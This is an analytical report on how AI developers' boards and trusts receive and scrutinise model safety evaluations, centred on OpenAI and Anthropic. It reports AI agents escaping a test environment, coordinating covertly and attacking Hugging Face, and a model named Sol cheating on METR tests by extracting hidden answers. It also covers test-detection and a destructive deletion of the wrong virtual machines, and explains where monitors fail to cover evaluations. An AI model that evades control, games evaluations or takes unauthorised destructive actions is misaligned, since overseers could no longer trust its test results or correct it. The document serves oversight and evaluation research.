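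In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, and described these figures as rough expressions of his beliefs, not the output of a model. He urged outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results that they can verify.

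His expertise can help the committee spot flaws in a test, but one more member adds little capacity for work such as reading thousands of transcripts. His access to the company's papers is also uncertain. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, but the California memorandum guarantees the information that comes with that role only to the committee's chair. The Foundation's announcement does not specify what he will receive.

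His appointment does address another commitment, which required OpenAI to have, by late October 2026, a second Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July, so neither counted. Vince had at least managed risk professionally, as chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

Christiano meets the requirement as Delaware describes it. California's version is less clear because it refers to a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025.

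### The Hugging Face attack as a test

OpenAI's agents escaped their closed test environment and coordinated with one another before they broke into Hugging Face. Some people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before the attack. An effective committee would have heard about some of these signs, or at least learned afterwards why it had not.

The dates below come mainly from Not For Private Gain, which took them from OpenAI's own accounts and press reports. The June entry comes from Blumenthal (2026), a letter Senator Richard Blumenthal sent to Altman on September 9. The last column shows what was public when the coalition wrote its report in early September.

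| Date in 2026 | What happened or was known at OpenAI | What reached the committee |
|---|---|---|
| May | From May 12, agents used an internal message board. A team noticed that agents on separate tasks were communicating, but OpenAI did not understand the significance. | Unknown |
| By June | OpenAI may have learned that agents were using an outside website and cut off their access, according to researchers cited by Blumenthal. | Unknown |
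| June 27 | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that they did not have to stop it. | Unknown |
| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it. | Unknown |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. | Unknown |
| Mid-July | Agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible. | Unknown |
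| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role. | OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. |

If nobody at OpenAI understood the message board in May, the committee could not have expected to hear about it then. The later warnings were easier to recognise. By June 27, staff had connected the suspicious activity to a particular test and decided to let the test continue. By July 7, agents had crashed a server and OpenAI had decided to resume testing. Both decisions concerned the safety of model development, which is within the committee's authority.

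Yet the committee's regular sources could easily have missed the incidents. Leadership briefings cover major releases, but these models were still in development, and reports on post-release monitoring come even later. Kolter's right to see the company's board papers would have helped only if managers had told that board about the incidents. Safety staff may have raised them in one of their regular conversations with the committee. Сизов reported that when Christiano's appointment became public, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's request for his views.

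In March, OpenAI publicly described how it monitored its internal coding agents. It later acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning, did not run on the evaluations involved in the attack. A committee member who asked whether OpenAI monitored its agents could have received an accurate but misleading "yes". The member would have discovered the gap only by asking which tests the monitors did not cover.

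The committee then had to oversee an investigation into events that may have included its own failure to act. Investigators needed to ask what the committee did with any warning managers gave it in June, and if there was none, the committee needed to find out why. Outside investigators also examined the agents' conduct, but their published findings concern the agents more than how information was passed to the board.

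Blumenthal asked Altman when the committee had learned of the breaches, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. He set a deadline of September 24. His letter describes the committee as a body that makes recommendations to the board, which was its role in May 2024. The committee can now require safeguards, so it would also be useful to know whether it ordered any after the attack.

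### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's response

In November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and put growth ahead of safety. The state has not yet proven any of these allegations in court.

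The opening paragraphs of California's complaint against OpenAI do not name the committee. But the committee is part of the Foundation's board, so its record could become relevant if the case turns to who was responsible for oversight. The complaint also quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The same sentence appears in the statement that Christiano, a committee member, published when he joined the board.

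California claims OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents. If the number is right, the committee can't rely on managers to choose which incidents to report, and needs a rule agreed in advance. For example, it could require a report within a day whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission. Under that rule, the committee could have heard about the problem well before the attack on Hugging Face.

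The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes OpenAI's earlier statements about the attack but no response to the suit. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more spending on ways to intervene quickly. These measures could help prevent another escape, but OpenAI does not say in the quoted statements how managers will inform the committee.

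OpenAI could provide that information in the annual public report on its mission that the agreements require. It had not published the first report by early September, when Not For Private Gain asked it to disclose how the committee learned of safety incidents and how much money, staff and access to technology the committee had received. The California memorandum requires only that the report show progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could comply without mentioning the committee.

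## What Anthropic's board and trust receive, and what other developers arrange

The chair of OpenAI's committee has a right to whatever managers send to the company's board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can request information under a contract with the company, and the trustees receive some information without asking under Anthropic's safety framework. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have mostly assigned the review of new models to their own executives and staff.

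### What the trustees can ask for

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, write that the contract lets the trustees ask the company for information or resources that are "reasonably appropriate" for pursuing the trust's purpose. That purpose is the same as Anthropic's own, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Testing whether a new model could help someone build a weapon clearly falls within it.

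The right to resources may matter as much as the right to information. Trustees who receive 5,000 transcripts need someone to read them, and trustees who doubt a test result may want to question the model themselves. The lawyers do not list the resources they had in mind, but an analyst's time and a few hours with an unreleased model would seem appropriate to the trust's purpose.

The company can refuse some requests. Morley and colleagues write that it may do so, for example, to protect confidential customer information or to avoid "clearly unreasonable expense or effort" that manifestly exceeds the benefit to the trust. Neither reason would normally justify withholding pre-release test results, because test transcripts usually contain no customer information and sending existing files takes almost no money or effort.

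The customer exception matters more after a model's release. If Anthropic found that a customer had used a model to plan a cyber attack, it could decline to show the trustees the conversations, even though they might be the best evidence of how the safeguards failed. The expense exception could apply if the trustees wanted a new experiment, such as retraining a model to remove its refusals. But the words "clearly" and "manifestly" set a standard that a merely expensive request would not meet.

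These are examples, so the contract may contain other exceptions, such as for legal privilege or security. A broad security exception could cover the most dangerous findings, which the trustees most need to see.

The lawyers also don't explain who settles a disagreement. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board decides what support is reasonable. If Anthropic's managers make that decision, the trustees may have to choose between accepting a refusal and starting a legal fight with the company they are supposed to advise.

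In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details of the trust. Without them, it is hard to judge how useful the trust's right to information is. The lawyers' summary is consistent with a contract that requires an answer within three days and explicitly covers unreleased models, which would be very useful before a release. It is also consistent with a contract that has no deadline and a long list of exceptions, which might be useless.

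### Who can change the trust's rights

AI Lab Watch's main concern was that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and said the required majority would grow as the trust gained power.

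The failsafe could also affect the information right. According to Morley and colleagues, the same amendment rules apply to the trust agreement, the company's charter and the key agreements between the trust and the company. Stockholders with enough votes might therefore be able to narrow what the trustees can see without changing their power to elect directors, which would attract less attention than changing that power.

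Anthropic's stock market listing has changed who those stockholders are likely to be. The company filed for an offering in October 2026 and set the price on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). Its seven co-founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters. Employees hold another class of shares that vote only on certain matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the commentator TheZvi, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

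On that reading, the trustees have more to fear from insiders than from outside investors. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, but their shares carry no ordinary voting rights. The founders include the chief executive and the president, whose decisions the trust is meant to check.

### What Anthropic's safety policy adds

A right to request information helps the trustees only if they know what to request. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, partly addresses this by requiring the company to inform its overseers.

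Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decided whether a model could go ahead. If they approved it, they had to share their decision with the board and the trust before acting on it, along with the underlying Capability Report and any internal or external feedback on the report.

But the policy only required Anthropic to inform the board and the trust, not to get their agreement. It set no minimum time between sending the report and acting on the decision, so Anthropic could have released a model the day after a trustee received a long report on it.

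Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, relies on risk reports. As GovAI explained, the board and the trust must approve a report when the case for proceeding depends partly on how much the model adds to existing risk. The policy gives them no such veto in other cases. Since April, Anthropic has also had to brief the trust regularly.

Approval gives overseers much more influence than a briefing does, because a trustee with doubts can withhold approval until more evidence arrives. A trustee who is only briefed can ask for that evidence, but the release may go ahead in the meantime.

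The case in which Anthropic needs approval is also one of the hardest to judge. Suppose its new model could give some help to a person planning a biological attack, and management argues that a competitor's model already gives the same help. To check this, the trustees would need to know how capable the competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work. They could not learn all of this from Anthropic's own test results, so they might need an outside evaluator who has tested both models.

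Regular briefings are still valuable because they can alert trustees to a problem they would not have known to ask about. If a briefing summarised a risk report or left out sensitive details, the trustees could request the full version under their contract. Neither of the two published exceptions seems to apply.

### The trust's power over the board

If management refused a reasonable request, the trust could press it through the board. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can elect and remove some of the directors who can. Those directors can also inspect Anthropic's records, though what they may share with the trustees depends on what the two sides have agreed.

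Anthropic's trust directly chooses three of the company's seven directors, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Other stockholders, among whom the founders have a majority, choose three more. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. The trust therefore controls fewer seats than suggested by The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), which reports that it elects four of the seven directors.

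Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust's majority therefore depends on a seat it can fill only with the agreement of a committee that includes a senior executive. The trust may never need that majority to get information, since a single director can inspect records, but it would need the majority to make the board overrule management.

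The listing also raises the cost of delaying a model. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Anthropic warns investors that its public mission may lead it to delay or give up opportunities. Directors who wanted to delay a release could point to that warning, but they would still face pressure from managers with very large bills to pay.

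### The directors and trustees

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which is the natural place to send model evaluations. In October 2026, The Standard named Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as members. Neither is an Anthropic executive, so the committee could be the independent one that Anthropic promised to designate under the White House Accord.

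Narasimhan is a physician with experience in the drug industry, where companies have to decide whether a product is safe using trial data that their own staff collected. That experience should help him question a biology evaluation, because he would know to ask who designed the test, what was left out and how large an effect it could have missed. It would help him less with a cyber evaluation, where he would need to know whether the testers had given the model good enough tools. Liddell is a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, which is useful training for checking management's figures but not for interpreting a transcript of an attempted hack.

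The committee also has only two members, so if one is travelling when a decision about a model is due, the other may be the only independent director who has read the papers.

Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, co-founded Netflix and studied computer science. In 2024 the trust appointed Jay Kreps, a software engineer who co-founded the data company Confluent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former AI researcher, probably has the most experience with frontier models of any director. He can explain a result to the others, but they cannot rely on him to check his own recommendation independently.

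The trustees also have more expertise in policy than in model testing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its share-offering document, describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health and was running the Clinton Health Access Initiative when he joined. Anthropic has since added Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Daniela Amodei says his value lies in anticipating how AI will affect workers and economies.

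Another appointee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is a legal scholar who co-led California's working group on frontier AI models. According to Anthropic, he also served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing research. He would bring a good understanding of what a developer should report, but interpreting the raw results of a cyber test requires different skills.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. One of them, Paul Christiano, was a specialist in technical AI safety, but he has since left and now sits on OpenAI's committee. The others were Shah; Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures. TheZvi describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and these backgrounds mostly support that view.

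A trust doesn't need five evaluators, however. Trustees with experience in government or charities may be good at noticing when an organisation is avoiding a question, and they could use their right to resources to hire someone who can check the technical answer. The lawyers' account mentions no such adviser, though it does mention an administrative trustee, a Delaware institution whose narrow legal role would not include reading test results.

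Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, cites an unnamed source who says the trustees often attend board meetings, advise on policy and safety, and earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but no shares. If this is right, they hear directors' questions and can judge how well management answers them. The pay is high enough to expect serious work, but neither pay nor attendance shows how many hours they spend on evaluations.

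### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other four developers each published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These versions show fairly well how the companies first approached the work, though later ones may divide it differently.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, staff draw up a response plan when a test result reaches an "alert threshold", meaning that a model may be close to a dangerous capability. Internal councils then review and approve the plan. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, led one of them, the AGI Safety Council. Its members can probably understand the evidence better than almost any outside director. They are also part of the company's leadership, so the council resembles OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group more than OpenAI's board committee.

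Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose Audit and Compliance Committee helps the board oversee major risks. In 2025, the board included Frances Arnold, who won a Nobel Prize for her work on engineering enzymes, and John Hennessy, a computer scientist. If they received biology and computing results, they would be unusually well qualified to question them.

Under Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates receive assessments of a model's capabilities and safeguards and make the final decision. This process is subject to internal audit and board oversight. The board's environmental, social and public policy committee oversees responsible AI. However, oversight of a policy can mean an annual discussion and does not require directors to see the tests of a particular model.

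Under Meta's framework, senior decision-makers inside the company conduct the final review, drawing on the work of internal and external researchers. Meta's Oversight Board is independent of management, but it deals with content on the company's platforms. Weinberg notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls more than half of the stockholder vote. A director who insisted on seeing the results against his wishes could therefore lose their seat at the next election.

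xAI's August 2025 framework relies on "risk owners", employees responsible for particular risks. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. SpaceX's directors now oversee AI models as well as rockets and satellites, so they have to divide their time between model evaluations and other matters such as launch safety.

In these frameworks, people who work for the company receive the evaluations and make the decisions. Directors may receive evaluations too, since a company could send them every transcript without mentioning it in a framework, and boards rarely publish their papers. Directors can also request information. An Alphabet director has the same inspection right under Delaware law as an Anthropic director. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State and SpaceX in Texas, so the law of those states would determine what their directors can demand.

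The White House Accord should make it clearer what the boards of Google, Meta and xAI receive, though not Microsoft's, since Microsoft did not sign it. Once a company names the board committee it promised, outsiders can at least ask the committee's members whether the reports they receive contain model evaluations or only assurances that someone carried them out.

| Body | What it receives or can request | Role in a release decision | Main uncertainty |
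|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Regular briefings, and information and resources on request | Approves the risk report in one case | Full list of exceptions and who settles disputes |
| Anthropic's board | A director's inspection right, and risk reports that need its approval | Approves the risk report in the same case, and can overrule management | How much evidence its safety and risk committee examines |
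| Google DeepMind's internal councils | Response plans for models that reach an alert threshold | Approve the plans | What Alphabet's directors see |
| Microsoft's AI governance executives | Assessments of capabilities and safeguards | Make the final decision | Whether the board sees results for individual models |
| Meta's senior decision-makers | Risk assessments informed by internal and external researchers | Make the final decision | What the promised board committee will receive |
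| xAI's risk owners | Information on the risks assigned to them | Manage those risks | What SpaceX's directors see |

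## Checking a summary that management has written

Most of what directors and trustees learn about a new model comes from summaries that company staff write. A summary can mislead a director even when every sentence in it is true, because the staff made choices that they had no room to explain. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that preceded Astra at OpenAI, show how much those choices matter.

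### From transcripts to a slide

Each test attempt produces a transcript of what the model wrote and did. Staff score the transcripts, judge the scores against a threshold and write a recommendation, which may reach the board as one line on a slide.

Before there are any transcripts, testers have to pick a version of the model and decide whether to leave its safeguards on. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested two checkpoints of Sol and a "railfree" version, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the scores of the strongest versions. This is the right way to look for danger, but the scores don't describe the product that customers use. The model's name can also be ambiguous. In August, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers an updated Sol while its coding tool, Codex, kept the July version, so two models were called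 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Testers also decide how much effort to put into elicitation. OpenAI plots many of Sol's scores as curves that show how well the model does with more or less reasoning. If a slide shows only one number, a director can't tell whether it comes from the top of the curve or the middle.

The scoring rule can matter just as much. Irregular, a security company, gave Sol 11 long hacking scenarios. Sol solved seven of them, but its average success rate was 28%. The seven solved scenarios are more relevant if an attacker can keep trying, while the 28% better reflects the chance that a single attempt succeeds. On the 60-question laboratory test that Astra later took, GPT-5.4 scored 65% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 83.8% if they counted as right ones. The threshold was 80%, so the model reached it only when refusals counted as right.

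Staff then choose what to compare the score with. On the most dangerous biology prompts, Sol avoided unsafe answers 94.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for GPT-5.2 and 95.8% for GPT-5.5, so a manager could truthfully report either an improvement or a decline. OpenAI chose the less flattering comparison, with GPT-5.5, and called the result a slight regression. It could also have said that unsafe answers rose by about a third, from 4.2% to 5.7%, which sounds much worse.

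The wording of the threshold matters too, because a director who hears only "below Critical" can't tell how close the model came. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyber attack by building working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Sol found promising flaws in hardened software and sometimes gained partial control of the program, but it never completed an attack, so OpenAI rated it below Critical. A model that broke into one hardened browser, or into several with occasional hints from an expert, might also stay below the threshold.

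The final slide might read "Biology High, cyber High, self-improvement below High, safeguards sufficient". This would match OpenAI's published conclusions, but the director would not learn that in UK AISI's tests, Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for GPT-5.5.

### What a 50% time horizon measures

METR, the research organisation that later sent staff to OpenAI as embedded assessors, was one of Sol's outside testers. Its best-known measure expresses a model's ability as the time people would need to do the tasks it can handle. METR staff introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), when leading models such as OpenAI's o3 could handle tasks that take people just under two hours.

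METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the model the same tasks, usually six times each. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not how long the model can work unattended, since models usually finish much faster than people.

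To find this length, METR fits a curve to the results. The model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 10 hours and β is 1, the model has one chance in three on a 20-hour task.

The curve is least reliable for the best models. In a March note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. A model that completes most of them fails too few to show clearly where its limit is, and METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable. Results below 16 hours can also change with reasonable choices of method. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but this fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR used only the tasks it had kept private.

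The number also applies only to the kinds of task tested. In an earlier note, METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

### Three honest summaries of GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) tested Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed details of the hidden tests METR would use to score it.

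METR normally scores cheating as failure. It also calculated the results with those attempts left out and with them counted as successes. A board could have received any of the three summaries below, and each would have been accurate.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | One-line summary for a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | METR's standard method gives Sol a time horizon of about 11 hours, close to that of Claude Opus 4.6. |
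| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Without the attempts in which Sol cheated, METR's estimate is about 71 hours and very uncertain. |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given | If any route to the answer counts, METR's estimate is more than 270 hours. |

A director who read the 11-hour summary would probably think Sol was an ordinary advance. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* makes the same comparison with Opus 4.6 and puts Sol behind another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos. A director who read the 270-hour summary might want to stop the release, because 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The 71-hour summary gives little guidance, because the top of its range is more than five years of full-time work.

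The results differ so much because a few long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. When METR left out the cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Both higher estimates are also far longer than any task in the test, so METR had to extend the curve well past its data.

The best scoring rule depends on what the director wants to know. If the question is whether Sol can do a long piece of research properly, cheating should count as failure, because copying a hidden answer is not research. A director worried about what Sol might do inside OpenAI's systems should take the cheating more seriously, since the ability to get around restrictions would make Sol dangerous there. But that director would learn more from the transcripts than from the 270-hour figure.

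METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on Sol's scores in other tests, which OpenAI had supplied. A fair summary could have been: "METR could not measure Sol reliably because the model cheated so often. Based on other evidence, some of which we supplied, METR does not think Sol is at the Critical level."

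In its system card, OpenAI reports that METR did not consider the measurement robust, but leaves out all three figures. The omission is defensible, since METR had no confidence in them. But readers of the card don't see the gap between 11 and 270 hours, which shows how much the cheating affected the test. OpenAI also suggests a fairly benign cause for the cheating, which is that Sol had become more persistent and better at following instructions.

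OpenAI puts METR's findings in the section of its system card that supports its own rating of "below High" for self-improvement. METR ruled out only the Critical level, which is higher than High, so a board slide reading "Below High, METR agrees" would be false.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. Directors should therefore ask for the version METR first submitted.

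### Reading "none observed"

A summary may report that testers observed no cases of some dangerous behaviour. How reassuring this is depends on how many times they looked.

Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of misbehaving in every run, and the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the others. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate of misbehaviour that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

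p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model never misbehaves in a set of test runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives an approximate 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 runs with no misbehaviour, the bound is about 5%, so the model might still misbehave as often as once in every 20 runs.

Testers can use the same reasoning to work out how many runs they need. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance that it behaves well in all n runs is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at 299 runs. To have a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would misbehave about 100 times daily.

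Some of the clean results for Sol come from far fewer runs. UK AISI gave Sol 10 attempts at a simulated network attack called Doing Life, and it never finished, so the upper bound on its success rate is about 26%. A director who read only "did not solve" would not know that Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of those attempts.

OpenAI's claim that it has not observed the worst kind of misbehaviour is harder to assess. Its monitor grades Sol's actions in coding work from 0 to 4, and the claim is about level 4. OpenAI gives no number of runs with this claim, so a reader can't calculate an upper bound on how often level 4 actions occur. Level 4 is also narrowly defined. It includes only actions that seem to be part of a broader misaligned plan, so deleting someone's cloud data without asking is level 3. OpenAI did find that Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5.

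Runs are often less independent than they look. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If 60 runs consist of six attempts at each of 10 tasks, and the model does the same thing every time it sees a particular task, the testers have observed only 10 independent cases, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 5%. The calculation also assumes that testers notice every case of misbehaviour. If they miss half, the upper bound roughly doubles.

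A deeper problem arises if a model behaves well only because it detects a test, since its clean runs then reveal little about how it will behave in use. UK AISI found no confirmed cases of Sol sabotaging safety research unprompted, but Sol showed signs of detecting the test in 3.2% of those runs. In a related test that started with sabotage already under way, the figure was 9%.

Discarding those runs would barely change the upper bound. But testers can count only the runs in which the model writes that it may be in a test, and a model that recognised every test without mentioning it could pass any number of runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Sol mentioned being in a test of its alignment in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the lower rate could mean either that Sol was less aware of the tests or that its awareness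 was harder to see.

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect and report such behaviour. METR said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, since it might have learned to hide its faults.

Replaying real work helps because it looks less like a test to the model. When OpenAI replayed past conversations and coding tasks with Sol, it found very few signs that the model was thinking about how someone would grade or monitor it. Directors should also look for a second test with a different design, since UK AISI's hacking exercise drew attacks from Astra that OpenAI's own test had not.

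### What OpenAI's board heard in 2022 and 2023

Management may also give directors incorrect information, which is a more basic problem than a misleading score. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, said in 2024 that he had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes on several occasions, Techzine reported.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives an example from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI ran with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one. If this account is right, she could have discovered the error at once by asking for the committee's record of its decisions, which she could have read without any technical knowledge.

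At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her testimony agrees with Toner's.

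According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Tasha McCauley, who was also on the board, was concerned that Altman was not forthcoming enough with the directors, and said the board's main way of overseeing the company was "being called into question".

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Murati now runs a rival company, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. The statement she described was made to her, not to the board, but if managers can get a wrong answer about whether a review is necessary, they may pass it on to directors in good faith.

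The evidence is weaker for the claim by Musk's lawyer that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. The lawyer put this to an expert on nonprofit governance, who said a board could not accept such conduct. But the expert was assuming the lawyer's facts were true (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), so his answer is not evidence that they were.

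Even an accurate list of approvals would have shown little about how good the reviews were. Toner said in her deposition that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial.

OpenAI disputed Toner's account of the dismissal. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), the company said an independent review had found that the board's decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". That finding concerns why the directors dismissed Altman, and the quoted statement does not address whether he had told them the truth about the GPT-4 approvals.

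At the trial, OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle what the board heard about safety reviews.

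### Why directors still need summaries

Directors can't solve these problems by reading everything. A single METR time horizon test produces about 1,000 runs. A director who spent 10 minutes on each would need more than four working weeks to read them, and METR's test is one of dozens. Delaware law allows for this limit on directors' time by protecting those who rely in good faith on reports.

Raw results can also be more misleading than a good summary. METR scores its tasks automatically, so if no one had checked the suspicious runs, it would probably have reported something close to the 270-hour figure. Its reviewers often need a week or two to run a test and correct the results.

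A single transcript can give too strong an impression. In one case OpenAI describes, a user let Sol delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it wiped three others instead, possibly destroying unsaved work. A director who read this might conclude that the model was reckless, but would need to know how often this kind of thing happened before deciding whether to delay a release.

A model's own explanations can mislead as well. In one of Apollo's tests, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A director who read Sol's guess in a transcript might easily mistake it for a description of the test.

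A director can check a summary without reading all the evidence behind it. It makes sense to ask for all the evidence behind the one or two claims on which the decision depends. The director can also read a random sample of transcripts. If a sample of 60 shows no sign of a problem, the problem probably affects fewer than about 5% of the whole set. Reading 60 transcripts at 10 minutes each takes 10 hours. Management should not choose the sample, and someone with technical knowledge may need to read the transcripts too.

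### Questions that expose a weak summary

- **Which version of the model did you test?** Staff should be able to name the checkpoint, describe what has changed since, and explain which safeguards were on.
- **How hard did you try to get a high score?** Staff should be able to describe the tools, the time and the level of reasoning they allowed the model.
- **What would the result be under another scoring rule?** Ask specifically about refusals, cheating and repeated attempts. If the model crosses the threshold under a reasonable alternative, the board should see both results.
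- **Why did you compare it with that model?** The immediate predecessor is usually the fairest choice. Human experts may be a better comparison for a dangerous skill.
- **Which words in the threshold kept the model below it?** A good answer includes the result that would have changed the rating.
- **"None observed" in how many runs, and on how many different tasks?** Staff should also know how often their monitor misses a case that they have planted.
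- **Did the model seem to know it was in a test?** If staff have only counted the times it mentioned this, they don't know the full rate.
- **What did the outside testers write before you summarised or approved it?** Compare their conclusion with the company's, including the exact threshold they addressed.
- **Where is the record of the approval?** If management reports that a safety group has approved something, ask for the signed decision, its conditions and any dissent.

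## Getting access to the model before release

Settling some doubts about a summary requires running the model again. For example, if staff tested it only with its safeguards on, the transcripts won't show what it can do without them. But "access to the model" can mean anything from watching an employee type prompts for half an hour to receiving a copy of the weights.

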